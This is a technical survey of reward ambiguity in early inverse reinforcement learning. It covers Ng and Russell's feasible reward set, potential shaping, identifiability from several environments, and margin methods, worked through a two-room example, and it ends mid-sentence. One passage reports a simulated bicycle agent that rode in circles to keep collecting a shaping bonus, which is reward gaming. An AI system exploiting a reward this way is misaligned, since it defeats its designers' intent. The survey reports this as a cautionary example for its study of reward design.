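# Reward ambiguity in early inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2010

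## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives each state of the world, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the reverse problem, in which a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The agent observed in IRL can be a person, an animal or a program. Many papers call it the expert, but "demonstrator" is safer because the agent may not be very good at what it does.

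Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. An observer must determine "the reward function that the agent is optimizing" from measurements of the agent's behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, reproduce Russell's wording.

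Researchers in older fields had studied similar problems. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the cost that a given rule for steering a system minimises. Economists and psychologists have long inferred preferences from choices, under the name of revealed preference. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on preference elicitation typically deals with single choices, while IRL deals with long sequences of them. Sequences are harder to interpret, because an observer who scores each step on its own would wrongly conclude that someone walking through the rain to a bus stop likes rain.

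Most papers of the next decade addressed a narrower version of Russell's question. The observer gets one environment, knows exactly how it responds to actions, sees either the demonstrator's complete rule of behaviour or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and looks for a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. This version drops the sensory inputs because it assumes the demonstrator sees the whole state of the world, which Choi and Kim think is often too strong an assumption. It also mostly drops the "variety of circumstances", which matters more here because behaviour in a second environment could rule out rewards that fit the first. Even perfect knowledge of behaviour in one environment is compatible with many rewards, a problem known as reward ambiguity. Sources differ on who first noticed it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch find the observation in Russell's abstract, while Arora and Doshi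 (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell (2000), whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was the first paper to give algorithms for the problem.

### The model and a world with two rooms

Nearly all of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. An IRL problem includes everything except $R$, and this incomplete MDP is written MDP\R.

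The smallest interesting case is a two-room world, whose states are rooms A and B. At each step, the agent can choose either room for the next step. A step spent in A is worth $x$, and a step spent in B is worth $y$. The discount factor is 1/2. The demonstrator always goes to A and stays there. An observer knows all of this except the values of $x$ and $y$.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. "Always go to A" is one; "always switch rooms" is another. The value of a policy from a state is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect from there on:

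$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

For the demonstrator in room A, the value is $x + x/2 + x/4 + \dots = 2x$. In room B, it collects $y$ once and then moves to A. The rewards from A start one step later, so they are worth half of $2x$, and the value is $x + y$.

The Q-value scores a single action. It is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy from then on:

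$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

If the demonstrator stayed in B for one extra step before resuming its usual policy, it would get $y + (x+y)/2$, whereas leaving at once gives $x + y$. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation gives a higher return in any state. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the values under an optimal policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to find a policy that achieves $V^*$ in every state.

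In these formulas, the reward depends only on the state. Choi and Kim make it depend on both the state and the action, which allows for actions that are undesirable in themselves. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use only states because observers usually know little about an action's value apart from where it leads, and a richer reward function would risk overfitting.

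A separate unknown number for every state is manageable with two rooms and hopeless on a motorway. The usual remedy is a linear reward. The designer picks a list of features $\phi(s)$, which are measurable properties of a state, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as their example, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Only the weights $w$ on these features are unknown. The drawback is that the designer has already decided what the demonstrator could care about.

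With a linear reward, everything about a policy that bears on its value fits into one short vector, its feature expectations. These are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the way:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

The value of the policy from its starting point is then simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. In the two-room world the natural features are room indicators: the first is 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then $x$ and $y$ themselves. For an agent that starts in B, three ways of behaving give these results:

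| Behaviour from B | Rooms visited | Feature expectations (A, B) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator: go to A and stay | B, A, A, A, … | (1, 1) | $x + y$ |
| Alternate | B, A, B, A, … | (2/3, 4/3) | $\tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{4}{3}y$ |
| Stay in B | B, B, B, B, … | (0, 2) | $2y$ |

Each pair adds up to 2, because the agent spends every step in one room or the other and the discounted steps add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The demonstrator's single step in B counts as much as all its later steps in A together, because it comes first and each step counts half as much as the one before.

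In practice, an observer is rarely given the demonstrator's policy and must estimate the feature expectations from recorded runs, or trajectories. Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each trajectory and average over trajectories. Because real recordings end, the estimate is a little inaccurate. For example, five steps of the demonstrator's path from B give (15/16, 1) instead of (1, 1), and each further step halves the gap.

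All this supposes a demonstrator that never slips. Ramachandran and Amir use a softer assumption, the softmax rule, under which the demonstrator picks better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ represents how confident the observer is that the demonstrator chooses well. In the two-room world with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, heading for A has a $Q^*$ value 1/2 higher than heading for B, from either room. The demonstrator then heads for A 50 per cent of the time when $\alpha = 0$, about 73 per cent when $\alpha = 2$, and more than 99 per cent when $\alpha = 10$. A visit to B would rule out these rewards if the demonstrator were perfect, but under this model it is only unlikely.

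### Two reasons for wanting the reward

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks that IRL can serve. One is reward learning, in which the observer wants to know the reward itself. Arora and Doshi report that Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the examples of foraging bees and singing birds, and refer students to the introduction of Ng and Russell's paper for more. Ramachandran and Amir add opponents in games. For example, a poker program could play better against imperfect people if it learned how much they care about money and which hands they favour.

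The other task is apprenticeship learning, where the observer wants to act as well as the demonstrator does. It is appealing because people often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down its reward function. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but they doubt that they could specify a reward function for driving well, with the right weights on following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes. Engineers with this problem adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Choi and Kim describe the same manual tuning in spoken dialogue systems, where designers have to balance the reward for a successful conversation against the penalties for a failed one and for asking the caller for more information.

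One project can have both aims. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers to recover the drivers' preferences, which they wanted to use for both predicting and recommending routes.

Reward ambiguity affects the two tasks differently. Suppose the true rewards in the two-room world are $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, but an observer infers $x = 0$ and $y = -1$. Both pairs make "always go to A" the best policy. A biologist who wanted to know what motivates the demonstrator would wrongly conclude that the animal is fleeing something unpleasant in B, when it is drawn to something good in A. An apprentice who wanted only to do well in these two rooms would be unaffected, because it would still go to A and stay there. Rewards that fit the behaviour without favouring it are a problem for the apprentice, because they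 give it no reason to go to A. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere.

Ramachandran and Amir also measure error differently for the two tasks. For reward learning, they measure the distance between the estimated reward and the true one; for apprenticeship, they measure how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. In the two-room example, the true reward is (1, 0), and distance is the sum of the errors for the two rooms. The estimate (0, −1) is at distance 2, but the policy it produces loses no value. The estimate (0.4, 0.5) is closer, at distance 1.1, but it sends the apprentice to the wrong room permanently. Arora and Doshi therefore advise against comparing rewards directly and prefer to compare the behaviour they produce. They acknowledge that this measure is also flawed, because two policies that differ in only one state can have very different consequences.

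By 2012 the apprentice's view had become the common one. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes most recent algorithms as less concerned with the actual reward than with a policy close to the demonstrated one. This goal does not fit well with the usual argument for learning a reward, since a learner that only needs to copy behaviour could copy it directly, state by state. Abbeel and Ng, and Ramachandran and Amir after them, reply that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. It is transferable because a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward as good as before, a point Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell.

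That argument needs the right reward, or one close enough to it, and an apprentice that picked any reward that fitted the demonstration may not have one. The ambiguity is harmless to the apprentice only while the world stays as it was during the demonstration. Suppose a third room, C, is added, worth 1/2 per step and open from both of the others. An apprentice that learned (1, 0) stays in A. An apprentice that learned (0, −1) leaves for C and from then on earns half of what it could have earned in A. Before C was added, the two were indistinguishable. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that a modeller faced with a large set of very different plausible rewards cannot interpret them, and so is unlikely to choose well which one to carry over to a new setting.

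### The main papers, 1998 to 2010

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts most of the founding work by how it handles ambiguity, into maximum-margin, maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods, and places Abbeel and Ng in the maximum-margin group. Their algorithm does look for a wide margin, the amount by which the demonstrated behaviour outperforms the alternatives, but it is a different kind of answer to ambiguity because its guarantee covers only performance.

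- 1998: Russell poses the question and offers no algorithm.
- 2000: Ng and Russell describe all the rewards that fit a policy and choose among them by a margin rule.
- 2001: Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, keep a probability distribution over utility functions, for decision trees.
- 2004: Abbeel and Ng guarantee the learner's performance and leave the true reward unknown.
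- 2006: Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning*, demand a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration.
- 2007: Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over rewards in an MDP.
- 2007: Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, tune the reward until a softmax policy reproduces the demonstrated actions.
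- 2008: Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, guarantee performance against the worst reward that their assumptions allow.
- 2008: Ziebart and colleagues choose the maximum-entropy distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's feature totals.
- 2009: Choi and Kim, in the conference paper behind their later article, extend Ng and Russell's margin approach to demonstrators that see only part of the state.
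- 2009: Lopes, Melo and Montesano, in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a distribution over rewards to decide which demonstrations to ask for.
- 2010: Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, rework the maximum-entropy answer for worlds in which chance intervenes between action and outcome.
- 2010: Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, restrict the class of tasks so that behaviour reveals the demonstrator's values more directly.

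## The set of rewards that fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by describing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. The description assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states it never enters. Because action names are arbitrary, the paper also relabels the actions in each state so that the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$.

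Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let $R$ and $V$ be the lists of rewards and values, with one entry per state. The equation for the value of a policy becomes

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because it equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, which converges when $\gamma$ is below 1. The term with $\gamma^t$ accounts for the rewards expected $t$ steps ahead.

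The other ingredient is the test for one-step deviations, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies to $a_1$ and every other action $a$ in each state:

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a_1}(s,s')V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a}(s,s')V(s').$$

The reward $R(s)$ appears on both sides and cancels, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. What remains is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$: the demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Replacing $V$ with its formula gives Ng and Russell's condition:

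$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

The inequality must hold in every row, so a world with $n$ states and $k$ actions produces $n(k-1)$ inequalities. Only $R$ is unknown.

In the two-room world, $a_1$ is "go to A" and the only alternative, $a_2$, is "go to B". The matrices are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - \tfrac12 P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

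Multiplying the inverse by $R = (x, y)$ gives the values $2x$ and $x + y$, as before. Both rows of the condition then become $2x - (x + y) \ge 0$, which simplifies to $x \ge y$. An observer who knows the demonstrator's full policy can therefore conclude only that A is at least as good as B.

### The shape of the solution set

Each inequality requires some weighted sum of the rewards to be at least zero, with no constant term. Multiplying a solution by a positive number therefore gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. A set with these properties is a convex cone. It always contains the all-zero reward, which turns every inequality into $0 \ge 0$. In the two-room world the cone is half the plane, and it includes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, −2) and (1000, 999.99). Ng and Russell call this multiplicity of solutions "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for all of their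 algorithms. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) adds a lowest and a highest possible reward for each state, which bounds the set but usually leaves zero inside it.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) picture the cone a second way. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted amounts of time it spends in each state, or on each action in each state. A reward is an arrow, and the optimal policies are the points that lie farthest in the arrow's direction. The solution set consists of all arrows for which the demonstrator's point is farthest.

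For an agent starting in room B, every policy lies on the line segment from (0, 2), which is "stay in B", to (1, 1), which is "go to A and stay". The demonstrator is at (1, 1). Any arrow that leans towards A, or is at right angles to the segment, makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. If the demonstrator were between the two ends, only the arrows at right angles, which are the rewards with $x = y$, would make its policy optimal.

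### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity comes from trivial rewards, which make every policy optimal and so fit any observed behaviour. No experiment can exclude them. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm should not try to recognise a demonstrator with a trivial reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like one that has a preference. An algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent would then misidentify the other. Under their definition of success, the algorithm may output anything when the true reward is constant.

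Ambiguity from rescaling is just as unavoidable but less worrying. A demonstrator with rewards (100, 0) acts like one with rewards (1, 0), because changing the units of reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every state also leaves the order of policies unchanged, because it adds the same amount, $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$, to the value of every policy. In the two-room world this amount is $2c$. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards produce the same optimal policies in every possible environment on the same states exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They suggest a standard form in which the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

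That result covers rewards that depend only on the state. Rewards that depend on transitions allow a much larger family of changes, known as potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were looking for safe ways to give a learning program extra rewards as hints. Careless hints can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an account of a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the bonus on each lap. Ng and colleagues' remedy is to choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and to add

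$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem is that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential, the original reward and the transition probabilities.

The reason is that the additions cancel along any path. An agent that passes through $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ receives the extra total

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

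In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, and discounting shrinks the last one left over towards zero. The sum therefore depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change. Klassen gives the proof using Q-values. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for $Q^*$ gives the same equation for the shaped reward, so every action in state $s$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the best action stays best. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can alter the optimal policy in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance.

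Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable without changing the best policy. In the two-room world with rewards (1, 0), choosing $\Phi(A) = 4$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$ gives a shaped reward of −1 for staying in A, −3 for leaving A for B, 2 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in B. The best policy is still to go to A and stay, although a reader might infer from these numbers that the agent likes arriving in A but dislikes staying there. From A, staying is worth −2, while leaving for B and remaining there is worth −3. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which the potential is the same in every state. In the two-room world, it is also the only kind of shaping that leaves the reward dependent on the current room alone.

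If rewards may depend on both state and action, shaping accounts for nearly the whole solution set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state an explicit form of it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, the form is

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')V(s') \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the demonstrator ever takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ \text{any penalty} \ge 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

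Any choice of the function $V$ and the penalties gives a reward that fits, and every reward that fits has this form. The part with $V$ is potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, averaged over the possible next states. The behaviour determines only which actions may carry a penalty. For any policy with one action per state, setting $V$ to 0 and every penalty to 1 gives a reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. This reward fits the policy perfectly but does not explain why the demonstrator chose those actions.

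The remaining ambiguity depends on what the observer sees. If the model includes a sealed attic that no action leads to, the attic's reward can be any number. The rewards of states that the demonstrator could reach but never does are only partly constrained. Suppose room B, worth −5, has a door to room D, worth 6. A demonstrator in A, which is worth 1, can stay there, for a value of 2, or go through B and settle in D, for a value of $1 - 5/2 + 6/4 + 6/8 + \dots = 1.5$. It stays in A, even though D's reward is six times as large. However long an observer watched, they could conclude only that D's reward is too low to justify going through B.

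With too few observations, the observer is also uncertain about the policy. A recording shows only what the demonstrator did in the states it visited, so Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent with the recording if it fits at least one way of completing the policy. More recordings reduce this uncertainty, but they do not reduce the other kinds if they all come from the same environment. In the two-room world, an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is optimal can infer $x \ge y$ from a single step into A and learns nothing more from further steps into A.

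### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether the ambiguity is harmless. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a demonstrator with reward $R$ would produce, and let $h(R)$ be what the observer wants to compute from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $h$. The answer therefore depends on both the source of the data and its use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) applies this distinction to earlier research and lists margin rules among the methods that can ignore the ambiguity, because their users want only to imitate the demonstrator.

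In the two-room world, the rewards (1, 0) and (−1, −2) differ by a constant of 2, and under both the only optimal policy is to go to A and stay, so an apprentice could use either. If each room also has an exit to a permanent state worth zero, an agent that leaves A collects the reward for its current step there and nothing afterwards.

| Rewards for A and B | Value of staying in A | Value of leaving by the exit | Best choice |
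|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Stay |
| (100, 0) | 200 | 100 | Stay |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | Leave |

The first agent stays and the last one leaves. Both prefer the same room, but they disagree on whether being in either room is better than being in neither, a choice the two-room world did not offer. Rescaling the rewards still does not change behaviour, as the second row shows.

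Amin and Singh's theorem about constants still holds, because it requires adding the constant to every state, and here the exit state was left out. If the exit state were also worth 2 less per step, leaving A would be worth $-1 - 2 = -3$ to the last agent, and it would stay. In practice, though, people who write models tend to give the end of an episode a value of zero without much thought, and a reward learned in a world with no ending need not fit that convention. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues require the potential used in shaping to be zero in terminal states.

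Potential shaping is harmless in new environments only if the observer applies the same formula there and the discount factor stays the same. The shaped reward from earlier gives −1 for staying in A and −3 for leaving it. If the discount factor rises from 1/2 to 0.9, staying in A is worth −10 and moving permanently to B is worth −3, so the apprentice moves. A demonstrator with the original rewards (1, 0) would stay in A, which is worth 10. New transition probabilities cause a similar problem when the observer has recorded the reward by state and action, because those rewards are averages over next states under the old probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to new dynamics or a new discount factor.

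### The demonstrator that slips

The solution set, which has been too large so far, can also be too small. Suppose the demonstrator goes to A 99 times in 100 and to B once. A policy that mixes two actions is optimal only if both actions are, because any chance of taking a worse action lowers the policy's value. A and B must therefore be equally good choices, which requires $x = y$. An observer who assumes strict optimality must conclude that this demonstrator does not care which room it is in.

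Metelli and colleagues make the general point that their explicit form depends only on whether the demonstrator ever takes an action, not on the probability of taking it. If the demonstrator takes every action in every state at least occasionally, the formula has no penalties left and only shaping remains, under which every policy is optimal. More data makes this worse, because a longer recording is more likely to include a rare slip. If a slip happens once in 100 steps, a recording of 10 steps will usually miss it, and the observer will infer $x \ge y$. A recording of 500 steps will almost certainly include one.

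Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) studied how the constraints on the solution set depend on the quality of the observer's information. Assuming finitely many states and actions, they compared observers who have an optimal policy, a perturbed policy or an incomplete policy. They found that their description of the solution space gives non-trivial rewards in closed form, without a search. This avoids the zero reward, but a non-trivial reward can still be the wrong one, as the reward that subtracts 1 for every untaken action shows.

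An occasional mistake should count as weak evidence, but a condition made only of inequalities cannot weigh it. The softmax rule can, because it relates how often the agent chooses A and B to the size of its preference, which strict optimality ignores.

Reward ambiguity is different from policy ambiguity, in which many policies, or random mixtures of them, have the same feature expectations. An observer who records only these expectations cannot tell which policy or mixture the demonstrator followed. A method can resolve either kind of ambiguity without reducing the other.

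### Watching the same agent in several tasks

Amin and Singh return to Russell's original question, in which the agent is observed in varied circumstances, and let the observer choose those circumstances. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from watching only one environment. Representational ambiguity consists of trivial rewards, rescaling and constants.

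By their standard, the observer of the two-room world has almost nothing left to learn, because every reward with $x > y$ has the same standard form, (1, 0). The exit example has three states, and its rewards can have different standard forms. The reward (1, 0, 0) is already in standard form, and the exit is tied for worst state. The reward (−1, −2, 0) becomes (1/2, 0, 1), where the exit is the best state. The agent behaves the same way in the two original rooms under both rewards, but the observer can tell them apart by showing it the exit once.

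Their algorithm for an observer who can build any environment has two stages. In the first, it pairs up states and lets the agent in each state either stay there or switch permanently to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state is better, so a knockout tournament can find the best state and, by the same method, the worst. In the second stage, the agent in each remaining state can either stay there or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent. An agent with rewards (−1, −2, 0) would be indifferent between staying in A and an even chance of B or the exit, which places A's reward halfway between theirs. Since each experiment tests many states at once and halves the uncertainty about each, the number of environments needed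 to get within $\varepsilon$ of the standard form for $d$ states grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can change the environment this freely. For an observer limited to a list of available environments, they propose always choosing the one guaranteed to shrink the volume of the remaining solution set the most. They prove that this greedy rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan with at most a logarithmic factor more experiments. Their test case was a 10-by-10 grid in which the experimenter could add walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The aim was to recover the ten-to-one ratio as well as the locations. Walls help because they change distances. An agent that heads for the best square from everywhere might also value a lesser one, and the observer can find out by using walls to lengthen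 the route to the best square.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who brings the same private reward to every task, such as a concern for courtesy on the road. Each task adds a known public reward, such as one for parking successfully, and the person maximises the sum. The public reward fixes the scale of the private one, so the only remaining ambiguity is an added constant. Identification is also easy for an observer who can choose the tasks. The observer fixes one state's private reward at zero, lets the person either stay put or move to that state, and varies a public bonus for staying. With the exit as the fixed state, a demonstrator with $x = -1$ would begin to stay in A when the bonus passed 1, and one with $x = 1$ would leave only when the bonus fell below −1. Halving the range of possible values each time brings the estimate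 within $\varepsilon$ after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

Their result for an observer who cannot choose the tasks is perhaps more useful. Tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and a program proposes a policy for each. A person corrects the program only when its policy would lose more than $\varepsilon$. The program keeps an ellipsoid around all the rewards that are still possible and acts on its centre, so each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the middle. The program needs at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ corrections, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values, and no method can guarantee fewer than about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the same task keeps coming up forever, the program never learns the reward, but it also stops making mistakes that need correction.

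Both papers still assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal. For demonstrators that follow a softmax-like rule known as entropy regularisation, Cao and colleagues showed that observations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose those environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method goes through the available environments in turn until it has a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations in the environment that would give the most information about the directions in which the reward is still uncertain. The directions an environment gives no information about come from potential shaping and from states the agent cannot reach there. In experiments, the method learned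 equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

### Estimating the whole set

If the observer is limited to one environment, another option is to report every reward that fits the behaviour, which recent papers call the feasible set, and postpone choosing among them. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Ng and Russell introduced this set implicitly, and a 2021 paper made it explicit and gave the first algorithms for estimating it from samples.

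Metelli and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. They treat two sets of rewards as close if every reward in either set has a near neighbour in the other. The observer may query the environment and the demonstrator in any state. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and tasks of $H$ steps, getting within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ requires a number of samples of at least the order of

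$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

and simply sampling everything equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many.

Ng and Russell restricted rewards to states, which makes the set of fitting rewards sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose the doors in the two-room world are unreliable, so that "go to A" leads to A with probability 0.51 and "go to B" leads to A with probability 0.50. If the demonstrator always chooses "go to A", an observer who knows these probabilities infers that $x \ge y$. An observer who estimates the first probability as 0.49 infers from the same behaviour that $y \ge x$. Metelli and colleagues construct similar examples in which an arbitrarily small error moves the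 set by a fixed distance. If rewards may also depend on the action and the time step, small errors have only small effects on the set.

All this assumes an observer who can ask questions. An observer with only recordings cannot determine the exact set, because parts of the environment remain unexplored. *Offline Inverse RL* instead estimates an inner set of rewards that certainly fit and an outer set of rewards that might. When the recordings leave out some states, the inner set can shrink to little more than nearly constant rewards.

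Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to use the set of rewards to act in a new environment: use any reward in the set, guard against the worst one, or do well on average across the set. The third only requires planning with the mean reward, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. But the cone is infinite and has no mean, so the observer first has to restrict it to a bounded region. In the two-room world with rewards between −1 and 1, the solution set is a triangle with mean (1/3, −1/3), and an apprentice using this reward stays in A when the exit opens. If rewards could range from −2 to 1 instead, the mean would be (0, −1), and the apprentice would have no preference between staying and leaving. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes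 entirely from the range the observer chose.

Several groups have tried to shrink the set by adding demonstrators instead of environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one and finds that the estimation problem becomes statistically harder. Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. The observer sets a limit on how much value each demonstrator could be losing, and keeps the rewards under which none exceeds its limit. This fixes the case of the demonstrator that sometimes goes to B by mistake. Suppose it does so one time in ten, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer allows an average loss of 0.05 per discounted step. Every reward with $x \ge y$ then fits, and so do rewards that favour B by up to 1/9.

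Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator tries enough new actions and its permitted loss is small enough. They also show that a collection of mediocre demonstrators can identify the rewards that fit an unseen optimal one, provided they cover the alternatives well. A demonstrator already at its limit narrows the set most, since any reward that would increase its loss is ruled out. The guarantees depend on the limits being true, and people who can say how much value a demonstrator loses usually know a good deal about the reward already. Even with true limits, the constant reward always remains in the set, because no policy loses value under it. A solver given only these constraints may return it, depending on how it breaks ties.

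## Choosing one reward by the widest margin

To choose a single reward from a set of candidates, an observer needs a rule that does not select a constant reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell propose "natural heuristics" that favour the reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

A simpler rule would require the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one. The inequalities defining the solution set would then be strict, so in the two-room world $x \ge y$ would become $x > y$. That excludes constant rewards, including zero, but almost nothing else. The rewards (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −2) all remain, as does (0.001, 0), which makes one room barely better than the other. A program that accepted any strict solution could return one as close to trivial as its numerical precision allowed.

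### The linear programme

Ng and Russell measure the margin in each state as the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. They add up the gaps over all states, subtract a penalty for large rewards, and maximise

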